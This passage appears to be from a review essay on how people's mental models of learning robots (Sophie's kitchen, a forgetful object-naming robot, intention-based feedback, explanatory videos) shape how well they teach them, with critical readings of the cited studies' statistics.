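A teacher may have to wait a long time for that third visit. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal's earlier report on the same experiment, explains that a reward can't affect Sophie's choice of action until Sophie is in the same situation again. This often happens only after a failure has sent Sophie back to the start, so improvements tend to appear from one attempt to the next.

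Thomaz and colleagues conclude that many participants quickly developed the right mental model. These participants were right about when improvement becomes visible, which was useful because someone who expects stages won't give up when a reward has no immediate effect. But a participant could also call Sophie a stage learner after imagining that it thinks over its last failure before trying again, which the program cannot do. The interviews don't show which explanation participants had in mind.

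### Why later rewards help the program less

It makes sense for the teacher to give more rewards later. At first she doesn't know whether the rewards do anything, so she has little reason to send one after every action. Once she sees Sophie improve, she has evidence that they are worth the effort. She might do the same with a child who had begun to respond to advice.

But Q-learning benefits more from early rewards. At first, Sophie chooses mostly at random because the stored values are nearly equal. Suppose it faces the shelf and can pick up any of five objects, each with a stored value of 0. A reward of 1 for picking up the bowl raises that value to 0.3, so Sophie will normally pick up the bowl next time. Later, when the bowl's value is 0.9 and no other value is above 0.2, another reward for picking up the bowl changes its value without affecting which object Sophie chooses.

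Value also spreads backward through the recipe slowly. A reward for putting the tray in the oven raises the stored value of that action only. The action before it gains value the next time Sophie gets that far, and the one before that on a later attempt. The sooner the teacher rewards a correct step, the more attempts remain in which its value can help Sophie choose the steps leading up to it.

Some rewards have to come late, since nobody can reward Sophie for using the oven before the robot gets that far. But teachers also lose avoidable training time when correct early steps go unrewarded while they are still deciding whether their rewards work. This loss can't have been disastrous, since nearly everyone succeeded, but the experiment did not measure how much training time it added.

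### Rewards attached to objects

People could also click on an object to attach a reward to it. Sophie's program ignored the object and treated these rewards like any others. The researchers had included this option only to find out what people wanted to communicate.

Many people used rewards to point out what Sophie should do next. Of the 18 participants, 15 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Other objects might reasonably go back on the shelf after use, but no correct sequence of steps includes putting an empty bowl or tray there, so these rewards must have been suggestions.

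Over the session many people stopped using object rewards, and several said the rewards did not seem to be working. They had learned from Sophie's behavior that clicking on the bowl did not make the robot pick it up. They had tried something that would work with a child, who can follow a pointing finger, and gave it up when the robot didn't respond as they expected.

But they had discovered only part of the truth. Nothing on the screen showed that each click had still rewarded whatever Sophie had just done, even if that was pointlessly putting down the flour. People may also have gone on giving ordinary rewards in advance. The researchers could recognize a suggestion by the object attached to it, but ordinary rewards had no object attached.

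During the lesson, people may even have come to believe, wrongly, that Sophie ignored negative rewards. The program gave a reward of −1 as much weight as a reward of +1. On average, 69.8% of people's rewards were positive, and most people already favored positive rewards in the first quarter, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage Sophie, or that they thought it was ignoring negative rewards because it did not visibly react to them. If people favored positive rewards because of this false belief, they must have formed it early.

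Thomaz and Breazeal tested both ideas in later versions of the game, published in 2008. According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary, people gave about as many negative rewards as positive ones when they could direct a reward at Sophie itself. In another version Sophie could undo an action, which made people feel that Sophie was not ignoring their negative rewards and sped up learning. People may therefore have had both reasons for preferring positive rewards. In a version with a separate signal for guidance, Sophie needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task, so the suggestions people had been trying to make were useful.

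### Whether the social treatment was unprompted

Thomaz and colleagues say that people treated Sophie socially even though the researchers had added no behavior to encourage this. They take this as a sign that people generally tend to treat other things as intentional agents.

They had added no such behavior, but Sophie had a woman's name, and participants read in the instructions that the rewards were "messages" and that "she sees" their color and size. They also read that clicking on an object tells Sophie what the message is about, as if they were saying "this is what I'm talking about", and that Sophie otherwise assumes the feedback is about everything in general. So participants had read about a learner that sees, listens and makes assumptions before Sophie had done anything.

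This wording matters most for the object rewards. People often say "this is what I'm talking about" to direct attention to a thing, so teachers could reasonably expect a click to draw Sophie's attention to the bowl. The wording may also have encouraged people to be kind to Sophie. It probably matters less for the rise in rewards, because someone who thought of Sophie as a machine would also have reason to use a control more once it seemed to work.

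The instructions also called the messages feedback, but most participants used some of them as guidance, so the instructions can't explain everything people did. However, the experiment had no group that trained an unnamed program by setting a "reward value", so it can't separate a general human tendency from the effect of the wording.

### When a robot learns and when it seems to learn

Sophie's teachers saw stages in a program that was changing all the time. The coupling scale of Dallas and colleagues, which sorts robots by when they learn, describes such cases well. They place each robot on it twice, first by when the program updates and then by when the teacher first sees a sign of an update. The two positions can differ at every level of the scale.

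| Level | When the program updates | How the teacher's view can differ |
|---|---|---|
| No coupling | Never | A robot that follows the lesson with its gaze can seem to learn all the time |
| Singular | Once, after the session | A robot that changes position between demonstrations can seem to learn between them |
| Iterative | At intervals, such as after each hallway it has driven through | She may notice an improvement only when it reaches a similar hallway |
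| Step | Continuously | She may notice only occasional jumps |

Some robots combine several kinds of update. One system that Dallas and colleagues reviewed made a fast update during the lesson and a slow one afterward, but the two looked to teachers like a single continuous process.

Sophie fits the last row because its program changed a value after every action, while its teachers saw changes mainly between attempts. A teacher can also miss a substantial improvement when a robot's success varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose more training raises a robot arm's success rate from 50% to 60%, and its teacher watches ten attempts before the extra training and ten after. There is about a 41% chance that she will count no more successes in the second ten than in the first, and she could then easily conclude that the arm had stopped learning.

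The scale is useful for describing a mismatch about timing, but there is little evidence yet about its effects. Dallas and colleagues selected 20 papers from the 195 references of an earlier survey, and they call the work preliminary. None of the 20 systems updated purely continuously, and the teachers' view is only inferred.

Comparisons between levels are also difficult because the robots may differ in other ways. In one of the reviewed studies, people who gave all their demonstrations before the robot learned anything gave more redundant ones, took longer and found the work more mentally demanding than people whose robot learned along the way. But the robots that learned along the way also asked for demonstrations at particular moments, and these requests may have helped as much as the earlier updates did.

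### How teachers respond to mistakes

A robot's mistakes can also show its teacher what the robot doesn't know. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed people six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm making a salad. In two, it correctly added lettuce or tomatoes. In the others, it failed to grasp a cup, spilled onion beside the bowl, poured from an empty cup, or added dishwasher pods to the salad.

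After each video, participants gave feedback and marked the part of the video it applied to. One group of 32 people could either rate the robot as good or bad, or give it an instruction such as "close gripper". Another 30 people wrote whatever feedback they liked.

| Response to a mistake, compared with a success | Fixed choices | Free writing |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a shorter part of the video | Yes | Yes, but the evidence is weaker |
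| Gave more detailed feedback | Yes, more instructions and fewer ratings | Yes, longer comments |
| Spent more time | Yes | No clear difference |

With fixed choices, the first two results are probably not independent, because an instruction to close the gripper naturally applies to one moment, while "good" can apply to a whole video. Each person also responded to all six videos, but Huang and colleagues used tests that treat the responses as independent, which may make the evidence look more precise than it is.

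Participants rated the mistake with the dishwasher pods as the worst, yet they answered it with a simple "bad" more often than they did the other mistakes. One explained that the problem was "not about movements, more like not knowing a concept" and would be hard to fix with a series of instructions. This participant had inferred from the mistake what the robot lacked and chosen feedback to match. A program that learned only from the rating would still have to determine which part of its behavior had been bad.

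These responses don't show whether people teach robots as they teach children, because a teacher would point out the moment of a mistake to almost any learner. The written comments offer a better hint. A few people encouraged the arm after it missed the tomatoes, and one wrote "you'll get it next time."

The videos show how people react to a single mistake, but not how their beliefs change over a lesson, because the robot never responded to their feedback. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier study by Chi and Malle in which people gave less instruction as a learner's inappropriate responses became rarer. This result and the rising number of rewards for Sophie could both be right, because an improving learner needs less correction and gives its teacher more to praise.

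*The Effects of a Robot's Performance on Human Teachers* (Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay, 2021) examines these effects in people who teach by demonstration. *RoboTeach* (Kassem, Gietl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how good a student robot is at the start from how fast it learns. A robot that starts well and never improves may do as well on its fifth attempt as one that started badly and is learning quickly, but only the improving robot gives its teacher reason to think that her demonstrations are working.

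### Teaching a robot that forgets

Few experiments on robot teaching last longer than one session. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023), 60 students each taught a robot the names of 25 household objects over five sessions, usually several days apart. The students placed an object in front of the robot, typed a name and saved as many images as they liked. Then they typed the name of an object on the table, and the robot tried to point to it.

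Each student taught a robot that ran one of three learning programs. One trained only on the current session's objects, so it lost most of what it had learned before. Another kept a compact summary of each object, and the third kept every image and retrained on all of them.

The students who taught the forgetful robot evidently noticed how badly it was doing. Their trust in it fell from 2.52 to 1.51 on a five-point scale between the first and last sessions, and their usability rating fell from 73 to 59 out of 100. By the end, they also considered it less competent than the other two groups considered their robots.

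People did not teach the forgetful robot very differently. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (Ayub, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) reports how 40 students, who appear to be the same people as in two of the three groups, taught the robots. The forgetful robot found 52% of the objects people tested in the first session and 26% in the last, while the robot that kept summaries stayed at about 54%. Yet the learning program had no clear overall effect on how many images people saved, how often they started a new round of teaching, or how often they retaught an object the robot had got wrong.

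Students with experience of programming robots were the exception. In the last session with the forgetful robot, they saved an average of 11.5 images per object, compared with 3.1 for the other students. They had apparently noticed the decline and were trying to make up for it. But extra images of the current session's objects can't restore the names the robot learned in earlier sessions, and the robots they taught were no more accurate than other people's.

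To help this robot, the students would have had to teach it the old objects again. Only six of the 40 did, in 11 of the 200 sessions. Ayub and colleagues later say that 45% of participants retaught objects from earlier sessions, but this seems to be a mistake, because 45% is the share who retaught an object from the same session.

The students had several reasons to overlook the forgetting. The researchers had told them that the robot would learn 25 objects over time, and the robot announced that each object "has been saved". Many students who taught the forgetful robot tested it mainly on new objects in the later sessions. Some named several cups "cup", so each new cup refreshed a name the robot would otherwise have lost.

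Even a failure with an old object was not very informative, because none of the robots was reliable. Suppose a robot finds half of the objects it remembers and a fifth of those it has forgotten. If a teacher starts with even odds that it has forgotten the mug, one failure to find it should make her 62% sure, and she would need three in a row to be 80% sure. A decline is not proof of forgetting either. The robot that retrained on everything got worse, from about 60% to 45%, although it had kept all its images.

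The belief that a robot keeps what it has learned is not necessarily anthropomorphic. A child who learns the word "fork" on Thursday still knows the word "mug" from Monday, but a computer also keeps a file it has saved. A teacher could therefore wrongly assume that the robot retains earlier lessons, whether they think of it as a pupil or as a machine.

This case also shows a limit of the coupling scale. The robot updated at the end of each round of teaching, and said "I am learning the objects, please wait" while it updated. Its teachers could therefore tell exactly when it was learning, but not that the update was also erasing earlier lessons.

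### Which beliefs a lesson corrects

A lesson can correct a teacher's false belief about the robot only if the belief leads the teacher to expect something that doesn't happen during the lesson. The teacher also has to be able to distinguish this mismatch from ordinary variation in the robot's behavior.

Beliefs about what a robot can do often meet these conditions, as do beliefs about whether a signal has the effect the teacher wants, as long as the effect should be visible soon. A person who clicks on the bowl and sees Sophie pick up the spoon has tested her belief within seconds and can easily repeat the test.

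Beliefs about how a robot learns meet the conditions less often, because different ways of learning can produce the same behavior. Sophie's teachers could not see which action had received a reward. The owner of a robot arm that trains overnight can't find out during the lesson that her corrections have not yet had any effect. If the arm fails again, she may think it needs more practice. These beliefs can last the whole lesson, and she may base many hours of teaching on them.

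Even clear evidence may not change a teacher's picture of the robot if the teacher has another explanation for it. For example, the people who trained virtual dogs kept rewarding dogs that were exploiting positive reward cycles, perhaps because the dogs just seemed distracted.

A false belief can also keep a teacher from running the test that would correct it. A teacher who is sure the robot still recognizes last week's mug has little reason to put it back on the table to check.

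## Experiments that correct the teacher's picture of the robot

If false beliefs about a robot make people teach it badly, correcting those beliefs should improve the teaching. Most experiments on robot teaching can't test this, because researchers have had to guess what teachers believed from how they taught. Sena and Howard, for example, guessed from when people stopped teaching. An experimenter can test it by correcting a belief in one group of teachers, leaving another group alone, and comparing how the two groups teach.

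This requires measuring both what the teachers believe and what the robot learns from them. The correction also must not tell teachers directly what to do next. If someone tells the owner of the kitchen robot to show it a small cup, her lesson will improve even if she still thinks the arm knows what a cup is. Few experiments meet all these conditions.

### Comparing what the teacher meant with what the robot learned

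*Reducing Mental Model Mismatch with Intention-Based Feedback in Human-Robot Teaching* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2024) introduced a score for the mismatch between a teacher's mental model and a robot's learning. In 2025, Richter and colleagues tested feedback based on this score with 150 people, who taught a robot to play a puzzle game by showing it sets of three tokens. Fifty got intention-based feedback, which compared what they had meant to show with what the robot had learned, 50 got feedback on performance, and 50 got no feedback.

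The teacher who wanted to show different shapes and colors, but chose two circles, got only one of her two rules across. A simple way to score this gap would be:

mismatch = intended rules the robot did not learn / all intended rules

The result here is 1/2, and Richter and colleagues also give 0.5 in their example of a partial match. But their printed formula gives 0 for that example, so either the formula or the example is wrong. Richter and colleagues posted the paper in January 2025, and its public record shows no corrected version, so anyone who wants to reuse the score will have to work out which is right. The error matters less for the experiment, because participants received whatever feedback the program produced.

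The score's name is also misleading, because a false belief and a slip in choosing tokens can produce the same score. If a teacher wrongly thinks the robot can guess her intention but happens to choose the right tokens, the score won't reflect her false belief. Hilpert and colleagues write that mismatches seem to come from teachers' intentions that don't fit the robot's learning process. That may often be true, but the score alone can't show it.

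The average result was 10.52 with intention-based feedback, 9.54 with performance-based feedback and 8.88 with no feedback. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 8.98, apparently a misprint.) The percentages in the paper imply a maximum of 13, so the averages were about 81%, 73% and 68% of the maximum.

Intention-based feedback therefore seems to have helped, but its advantage over performance-based feedback is uncertain. Richter and colleagues compared the two with a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. The t value was 1.66, which for two groups of 50 gives a p-value of almost exactly 0.05. A two-sided test would give about 0.10. The true difference could plausibly be anything from a 0.2-point disadvantage to a 2.1-point advantage. The advantage over no feedback was two-thirds larger, at 1.64 points, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

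Participants who got intention-based feedback did not report understanding the robot better. They rated their understanding at 2.06 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other two groups. Richter and colleagues admit finding no improvement in explicit understanding, yet report the hypothesis in question as supported.

Their reading has some merit. People who keep finding out that the robot has learned something other than what they meant may feel that they understand it less, even as they come to understand it more. They may also have developed a sense of which tokens work without being able to explain it. But the feedback could equally have improved their teaching without improving their understanding of the robot.

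A prediction test would distinguish between these explanations better than a rating. The researchers could show each teacher two circles and a square in three colors and ask what the robot would learn. A teacher who answers "different colors and shapes" has the wrong picture of the robot, even if she thinks she understands it well.

### Explaining why a lesson failed

Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020), in *Why robots should be technical*, tried to correct people's mental models by telling them how a robot worked. Each object carried a printed marker similar to a QR code, and the robot learned the object's name by storing the marker's number together with the name it heard. Unlike a child, it did not recognize the object itself. To teach it, a person had to say "Learn an object!", hold the marker in front of a camera, and then say, for example, "This is a cup".

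In an online study, 122 people watched a successful lesson and then three failed ones, and tried to explain each failure:

- In one video, the teacher turned the marker sideways, so the camera couldn't detect it.
- In another, she said "It is a cup". The robot's program could interpret only certain sentences, and this was not one of them.
- In the third, she named the object before showing it, although the program expected to see the object first.

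Each time, the robot reported only that something had gone wrong, then ended the lesson. A teacher who had just said "It is a cup" could easily conclude that the robot hadn't seen the cup, and hold it closer to the camera.

Some participants watched an explanatory video before the lessons. It described the camera, the speech recognition and the fixed sequence of steps, and it avoided comparisons with people. For example, the video said that the microphone processed speech input, because "the robot hears" would have implied that it hears as a person does. Other participants saw a live display of the robot's state during the lessons. The display drew a box around each marker the camera detected and showed an icon for the current step. It also showed the conversation as a chat, with green bubbles for sentences the program could interpret and red ones for those it couldn't. A third group got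 both the video and the display, and a fourth got neither.

The table compares how well each group explained the failures with the group that got neither.

| Help | Marker turned away | "It is a cup" | Name before object | All three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory video only | Better (p = 0.02) | No clear difference (0.89) | No clear difference (0.59) | No clear difference (0.22) |
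| Live display only | No clear difference (0.21) | No clear difference (0.66) | No clear difference (0.25) | No clear difference (0.75) |
| Both | Better (0.002) | Better (0.04) | Better (0.02) | Better (0.0002) |

The display would have shown "It is a cup" in a red bubble, but this did not clearly help people who hadn't watched the video, who may not have known what the color meant. Hindemith and colleagues think the video and the display complement each other, because the video makes the display easier to read and the display shows how the facts in the video apply to the lesson. The results fit this explanation well. They also say that the display alone made people worse at explaining two of the failures, but neither difference from the group without help was significant. With only 24 people in that group, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit of either kind of help.

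Before the failures, Hindemith and colleagues had asked everyone to list the robot's parts and abilities. People who had watched the video mentioned the microphone more often but did not list more abilities. They had learned some facts about the robot, but those facts alone did not clearly help them on two of the three failures.

People who explained all three failures rated the robot about 0.8 points less humanlike on a standard questionnaire than people who explained none. They also rated it easier to use. Hindemith and colleagues take the lower humanlikeness ratings, the result most relevant to anthropomorphism, as further support for their approach. But they did not assign people to these groups. Learning how the robot worked may have made it seem less human, or people who already thought of it as a machine may have found the failures easier to explain.

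Nobody in the study taught the robot, so the experiment can't show whether a better explanation leads to a better lesson. A teacher could also have avoided two of the failures without any explanation, by using the same words in the same order as the person in the video of the successful lesson. People who explained these failures often said they had compared them with that video. Hindemith and colleagues cite a similar result from Cakmak and Takayama, who compared a manual, a video and a tutorial for people programming a robot by demonstration and found that videos of the interaction prepared people best.

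Ramaraj also tested whether people could explain the robot's failures. They did much better when an instruction used only common terms than when it involved terms specific to the robot, such as "medium block", which confused the instructor who had called the block green. When people could question the robot about its surroundings or see a visualization of what it knew, their accuracy on the harder failures improved significantly. An instructor who asks the robot what it sees, and is told "a small block and a medium block", can work out that it has no word for green.

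A robot could make such questions unnecessary by making its first answer more informative. Ramaraj planned to compare "I don't see that" with "I don't see a blue block" and "I don't know what a blue block is". From the last answer, the instructor could learn that the robot lacks a concept and which one to teach next.

### Showing teachers how the robot behaves

Teachers can also learn about a robot by watching it, if someone chooses the right behavior to show them. In a 2022 review, *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, Booth, Sharma and colleagues used two theories of how people learn concepts to examine 35 earlier works.

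According to the variation theory of learning, people have to see the features that matter vary before they can tell them apart from those that don't. For each feature, the theory prescribes four steps in a fixed order. Suppose the owner of the kitchen robot has shown it how to grasp a mug and wants to know how far it can generalize to other positions:

| Step | What changes | What she would watch |
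|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | The arm grasps the same white mug in the same place several times |
| Contrast | Only the feature she is learning about | The arm tries the same mug 5, 10 and 20 cm away from that place |
| Generalization | Everything except that feature | The arm tries different cups, all 10 cm away |
| Fusion | Everything | The arm tries different cups in different places |

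The contrast step would have helped the teacher who assumed that each demonstration covered 25 cm of the shelf on either side, because she would have seen the arm miss the mug at 20 cm before planning her lesson. She would then have learned in the generalization step whether the arm also succeeds at 10 cm with other cups.

None of the 35 works followed the whole sequence. When people train a robot with feedback, they usually start with fusion, because the robot's situation, its actions and often its policy all change while they watch. Booth and colleagues mention a study by Sequeira and Gervasio that shows how hard it is to choose the right amount of variety. People who saw too much became confused about what a program could do, and those who saw too little overestimated or underestimated its competence.

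The review contains no new experiment, so its advice about the sequence is still a proposal. The closest evidence comes from Bajcsy and colleagues, who had people correct a robot arm by pushing it. One version of the program could change its estimates of several features after a push, while another changed only the feature the push had affected most. The second version learned better. Booth and colleagues suggest that changing one feature at a time would also help the person. That is plausible, but the two versions also interpreted the same push differently, which could explain the result even if people understood the robot no better.

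Booth also argues in Zewe (2022), *How to help humans understand robots*, that people need to see a robot make mistakes, because they need negative examples "to understand what the robot is not". A later thesis, Narayan (2025), *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested this by having people learn the policies of two simulated robots, one of them a taxi that had to deliver a package while avoiding mud. Some participants saw the robot take a wrong route and had to correct it. Seeing such mistakes and explaining their own reasoning helped people remember the policies over time.

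The method came from mathematics lessons. In one experiment that Narayan describes, pupils who had to explain and correct wrong answers about decimals did better on a later test. The wrong answers came from common misconceptions, such as the belief that a decimal with more digits must be larger. A robot's designer could address untrained teachers' misconceptions in the same way, for instance by showing them the arm failing to grasp a blue cup after a lesson with white ones.

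Narayan's participants, though, had few beliefs about the robot to correct. The display replaced the mud with yellow squares so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. The experiment therefore suggests that mistakes help people form a picture of a robot from scratch. It doesn't show that mistakes replace a picture based on children or pets. Participants also didn't teach the robots, but only predicted what they would do.

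### Choosing a better comparison

The other theory in the review, analogical transfer theory, says that people make sense of something unfamiliar by comparing it with something they know, and then expect the two to work alike. Booth and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that looks like a car but has wheels that let it move in any direction. A pedestrian who thinks of it as a small car won't expect it to slide sideways. Booth and colleagues advise designers to guide people to a comparison that fits, rather than leave them to find their own.

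They think the comparison can sometimes be with a living thing. They praise work by Takayama and colleagues, who used principles from animated films to make a robot's movements easier to follow. Robots often pause to plan and then move suddenly, which catches people off guard. A robot that visibly prepares to move, as an animated character would, gives people some warning.

Hindemith and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that robots should make their technical workings clear instead of simulating biological behavior. They mention an earlier finding that adults prefer explanations in terms of a robot's goals, but believe such explanations create unrealistic expectations of its mental abilities.

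Much of this disagreement disappears if one asks what each comparison helps people predict. Someone who compares a robot with an animated character may correctly predict that it is about to move, but wrongly predict that it will understand "It is a cup". Comparing it with a barcode scanner would help people predict the failure with the turned marker, but little else. Participants explained the marker failure far more often than the other two, which Hindemith and colleagues attribute partly to people's experience with QR codes. But that failure was also the easiest to see, so the study can't show how much the comparison contributed.

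No single comparison is likely to cover everything a teacher needs, but Beierling and colleagues warn that explaining all of a robot's hardware or software would overwhelm users. They look instead for the part people need to know to use the robot. For the object-naming robot, this would include which sentences it accepts and in what order, but probably not how it stores the names.

### Better cues or better understanding

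People can teach better without learning anything about how the robot learns. The clearest example is the ten people who got a step-by-step strategy for teaching Simon. Cakmak and Thomaz told them what to show, but not how the program used it. They spent about 18 seconds on each example or question, compared with 11 for the group told only to use as few as possible. But they needed fewer, so they would have taken an estimated 56 seconds to get Simon classifying correctly, compared with 80 for the other group.

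These teachers tended to change the same property twice, which shows the limit of giving people a strategy without explaining it. The second concept they taught was "ice cream", a circle above a yellow triangle. Once a teacher has shown Simon that the figure is no longer an ice cream when the triangle is pink, the program knows that the triangle's color matters. A green triangle would tell it nothing new, so the teacher should change a shape next. Someone who knew how the program eliminated rules would have a reason to do that. Only three of the ten teachers narrowed Simon's rules to the single right one, whereas eight of 20 had done so with the first concept, before they got any advice.

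A cue also works only if the teacher knows what it means, which is itself a small part of an accurate mental model. The red bubble did not clearly help people who saw the display without the explanation, and the PR2's gaze improved teaching only among students who interpreted it correctly. The PR2 study comes closest to showing that understanding a robot improves teaching, but it did not assign students to understand the gaze, and those who understood it may have been better teachers anyway.

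Cues also differ in how much information they give the teacher. Hindemith and colleagues cite an experiment by Otero and colleagues in which a robot commented on people's demonstrations. Most people repeated the same demonstration until the robot responded positively. They knew that something was wrong but not what to change. Intention-based feedback has an advantage because it shows the teacher which part of the lesson the robot has not learned.

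People do not seem to need a more accurate picture of the robot to teach it better in a short lesson on a task that the designers know well. None of these experiments has shown that understanding how a robot learns made people teach it better. False beliefs may still cause bad teaching, but good advice alone could have produced most of the improvements in these lessons.

An accurate picture of the robot should matter more once the feedback stops. Adding a round to Richter and colleagues' experiment could test this. Every group would teach a new rule without feedback and predict what the robot will learn from each set of tokens. If the people who had received intention-based feedback still taught better and also predicted better, they would probably have learned something about the robot. If only their teaching was better, they might just have picked up a useful habit, such as checking all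 three shapes. That habit would be enough for the puzzle but wouldn't help them much with a robot that learns differently.
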